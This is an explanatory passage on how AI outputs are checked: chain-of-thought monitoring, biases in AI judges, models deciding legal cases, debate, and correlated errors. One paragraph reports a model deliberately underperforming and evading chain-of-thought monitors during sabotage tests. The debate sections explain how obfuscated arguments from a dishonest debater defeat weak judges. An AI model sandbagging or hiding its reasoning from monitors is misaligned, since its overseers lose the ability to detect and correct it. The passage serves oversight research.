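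In another kind of test, researchers cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake, and the answer often stays the same. When it does, the model evidently didn't need those steps. But a model that can solve an easy problem without written reasoning may still need it for a harder one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Faithfulness also varies with the model and the problem, according to research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), so a good result for one model may not hold for another.

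Developers also read chains of thought for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't, which works only if those signs appear in the text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that such monitoring works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately do badly without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

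Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so they show what the model can do under pressure rather than how it normally behaves. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to check a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

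## AI models as judges, and debate as a check on them

People are slow and expensive judges of AI answers, so developers often give the work to another AI model. The judge's prompt contains the question, one or more answers, and a description of what makes an answer good. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) mentions two common formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers, and in direct scoring, it scores a single answer.

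Developers use the verdicts to rank models and as a training reward in place of human ratings. Training on the verdicts carries the same risk as training on human approval. If the judge gives long answers higher marks, for example, the model will learn to write at length.

### What sways an AI judge

Researchers isolate a bias by comparing answers that differ in only one respect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs for which the right verdict was a tie. Some pairs contained the same answer twice, so any preference came from the order. Others paired an answer with an expanded version of itself.

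The best-known fault of AI judges used to be a preference for whichever answer came first (or second). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared judges from 2024 and 2026 and found that this preference had almost disappeared. But all five general-purpose judges from 2026 were still biased by length, and were also affected by emotional wording and appeals to authority. Some emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so adding more judges would not have helped much.

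Models also tend to favour their own answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this bias in models that judge text and images, and those models were even more sensitive to length than to order. The bias could arise because a model that makes a mistake when answering may well make the same mistake when judging.

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions about a piece of evidence and were then told that an expert disagreed. The last column is calculated from the other three.

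| Model | Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,984 | 395 | 76 | −16 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,986 | 292 | 73 | −11 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 250 | 28 | 6 | −9 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 250 | 16 | 4 | −5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 249 | 3 | 4 | 0 points |

For most models, about four in five changes were for the worse, but a model that starts out right 80 percent of the time would get the same proportion by changing its answers at random. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a problem. Even so, a judge that never gave way wouldn't be ideal, because a real expert who disagrees is often right.

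Fluent reasoning can mislead an AI judge as well. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), weaker judges often accepted wrong answers merely because they came with reasoning. Stronger judges were more selective, but well-written wrong reasoning still fooled them. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the model o4-mini judged solutions in which researchers had altered a step. When it missed the change, it tended to write that the step "directly follows". It missed more changes in steps with words like "let" and "substitute", and caught more in steps with fractions and square roots, which it could check.

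### AI models deciding legal cases

Some researchers have given AI models the same cases as human judges. In one experiment, 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) later gave the case to GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with students in the same experiment. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, and Posner and Saran could not make GPT-4o decide like the judges by changing the prompt.

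Later work also found that AI models follow rules closely. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The models made no mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two.

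The models were also more consistent than people, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were, and suggests that models can therefore be more accurate. But if judges as a group punish some kind of offender too harshly, a model that matches their average will do so every time.

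A skilled advocate can still sway a model that resists sympathy. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales that had divided the real judges. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judge set-ups decided who should win. Chance determined which side each advocate took, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to more than 90 percent of cases, depending on the judge.

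That isn't necessarily a fault, since the better advocate may have found better legal points. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having a model argue against a copy of itself that had also seen the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so legal content has some effect on who wins.

The order in which the parties are presented is not a legitimate reason for a ruling to change. When Suttle and Lillis reversed it, between 11 and 58 percent of rulings changed, depending on the model used as judge. Some of these changes reflect ordinary instability. When given no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time, so two runs of the same prompt could differ in up to 15 percent of cases. Instability alone could therefore explain why 11 percent of its rulings changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave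 its usual answer at least 95 percent of the time but changed 16 to 18 percent of its rulings, which is harder to attribute to instability.

The order of evidence matters too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reused the criminal cases that Wojciechowski and colleagues had given to Polish lawyers and laypeople. The models rated guilt from 1 to 10, either only at the end or also halfway through. The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

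| | One rating at the end | Ratings halfway and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Asking for an early opinion increased the recency effect in all three groups. The effect was much smaller in the newer model than in people, but it was still present. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by only about 0.3 points.

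Models have also acted as mock jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave them varied personal profiles and had them read emotional statements from defendants. The models' early impressions tended to last, a statement could help or harm the defendant, and political outlook or affinity with the defendant influenced verdicts. Posner and Saran, by contrast, found indifference to sympathy, perhaps because the models in the 2026 study were playing particular people. Models may not play people well, however. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell tested whether GPT-4, Claude and Gemini could faithfully reproduce jurors' reasoning and concluded that they could not.

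None of these experiments tests for coherence shifts. A test would have to repeat the Quest design with a model in place of the students. Bessis and colleagues asked only about guilt, and an order effect isn't enough to show coherence shifts, since Engel and colleagues found one in people that coherence shifts did not explain. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) comes closer. It asks a model how probable something is on the evidence alone, then introduces a decision with payoffs and asks again. Any change beyond random variation means the decision affected the belief. But this tracks a single belief rather than ratings of separate items of evidence.

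### Two models argue before a weaker judge

Courts protect themselves from a persuasive advocate by letting the other side reply. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar check for AI, called debate. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who is right.

Debate can let a weak judge settle a question that is too large to check directly. Suppose two models give different totals for 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to check only one invoice. The first model gives a subtotal for each half. If its total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the second model identifies which half to examine. They repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds one invoice is left, and the judge checks it against the first model's figure.

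*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a mathematical result behind this. If both sides argue as well as possible, a judge with limited computing time can use debate to answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Real debaters don't argue perfectly, so the result doesn't guarantee that debate will work this well in practice.

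The early experiments were encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read, though they could quote passages to the judges. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48 percent without help to 76 percent, and that of human judges from 60 to 88 percent. The quotations probably explain much of the gain, because they gave the judges evidence they otherwise lacked.

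Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate was better on every task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary use of a chatbot has the structure of consultancy, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. It also cites an earlier experiment in which human consultants advised judges. Many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

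### Where debate falls short

More recent results are mixed. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. When the models were 400 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven, oversight succeeded 52 percent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 percent in the other three games. Success fell in all four as the stronger model improved. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate as a source of training rewards and concluded that a critic's arguments help a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answer.

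*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, all about scientific and technological discoveries. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85 to 90 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent. The rise was barely statistically significant, and the fall was not significant. If debate had no effect, about two in 40 experiments would still produce a result as strong as that rise by chance. The safest reading is that debate does not reliably help AI judges, even when it helps people.

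Debate has another problem that better debaters might not solve. In the invoice example, the honest model can always identify which half is wrong. But suppose a dishonest model gives a 100-step argument with one false step, and the honest model can detect that the conclusion is wrong but not which step fails. If the judge has time to check five steps, picked at random, the chance of finding the false one is 5 percent. The honest model can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest model would make the same objection to a sound argument, so the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1.

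Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to avoid it. Their proof assumes that small errors in judging each step don't change the conclusion, and it isn't clear how many real arguments meet that condition.

Debate also does nothing about the bad lot, since the true answer may be one that neither model defends.

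### Checks that do not depend on the account

A judge can settle some questions without weighing arguments. Running a program shows what it does with a given input, however well or badly its author explains it. But the test can miss faults that appear only with other inputs, which is how faulty programs got past Wen's evaluators.

A formal proof goes further, because it covers every case. The author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks each step against fixed rules, so fluent wording makes no difference. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended. Most questions outside mathematics and software, including whether Johnson went back to the bar for revenge, can't be put in this form.

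Checking sources works for a wider range of questions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models took the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Human examiners found that the models' written rulings cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions, including an invented Article 514(4). Anyone with a copy of the statute could catch that. (An AI judge marked the same papers, and its results differed substantially from the examiners'.)

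An answer can pass such a check and still mislead. *JANUS* (2026) gave models three favourable and three unfavourable facts and asked for a report, with or without an institution's goal to serve. It then looked for lopsided reporting, such as omitting more of the unfavourable facts or describing them more vaguely. Every sentence of such a report may match its source, so the reader needs the full set of facts to notice an omission, much as Sally Clark's jurors needed Harry's test results.

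When an answer can't be checked by running or looking something up, a developer can have several models solve the problem without seeing each other's answers, which at least prevents one from copying another's mistake. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested a similar precaution. A model made approval decisions after reading three earlier cases, some with the wrong outcome on record. In borderline cases, these errors shifted its decisions by about 16 points. The shift was 8 to 11 points when a model first re-decided the earlier cases without seeing the recorded outcomes. There were only 34 borderline cases, so the improvement could be due to chance.

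### When separate models make the same mistake

Models that have never seen each other's answers can still share errors, because they learn from much of the same text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one collection of 349 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become harder to catch by comparing their answers.

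AI models also share errors when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company, so choosing judges from several companies may not help. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, the difference between two systems was statistically significant when the researchers counted every judge's vote as independent, but not when they allowed for shared errors.

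Forecasts provide a more dramatic figure, though it needs some care. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three forecasts with that correlation is worth about as much as having 1.2 independent ones:

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

The researchers contrast the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 70 percent chance would have identical errors. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects unpredictable events rather than a shared flaw. The human figures also come from different questions.

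Rough estimates of fixed quantities avoid that objection, because the answer doesn't depend on future events. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on such estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average, so averaging many of them removed the random variation. But different models' averages were wrong in similar ways, with errors that had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. If the models had erred independently, combining all 15 should have reduced the error almost fourfold, but in one analysis combining them made no difference.

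Keeping the models apart does not correct errors they learned from the same material, just as arson investigators who had never met could share mistaken beliefs about burn patterns.
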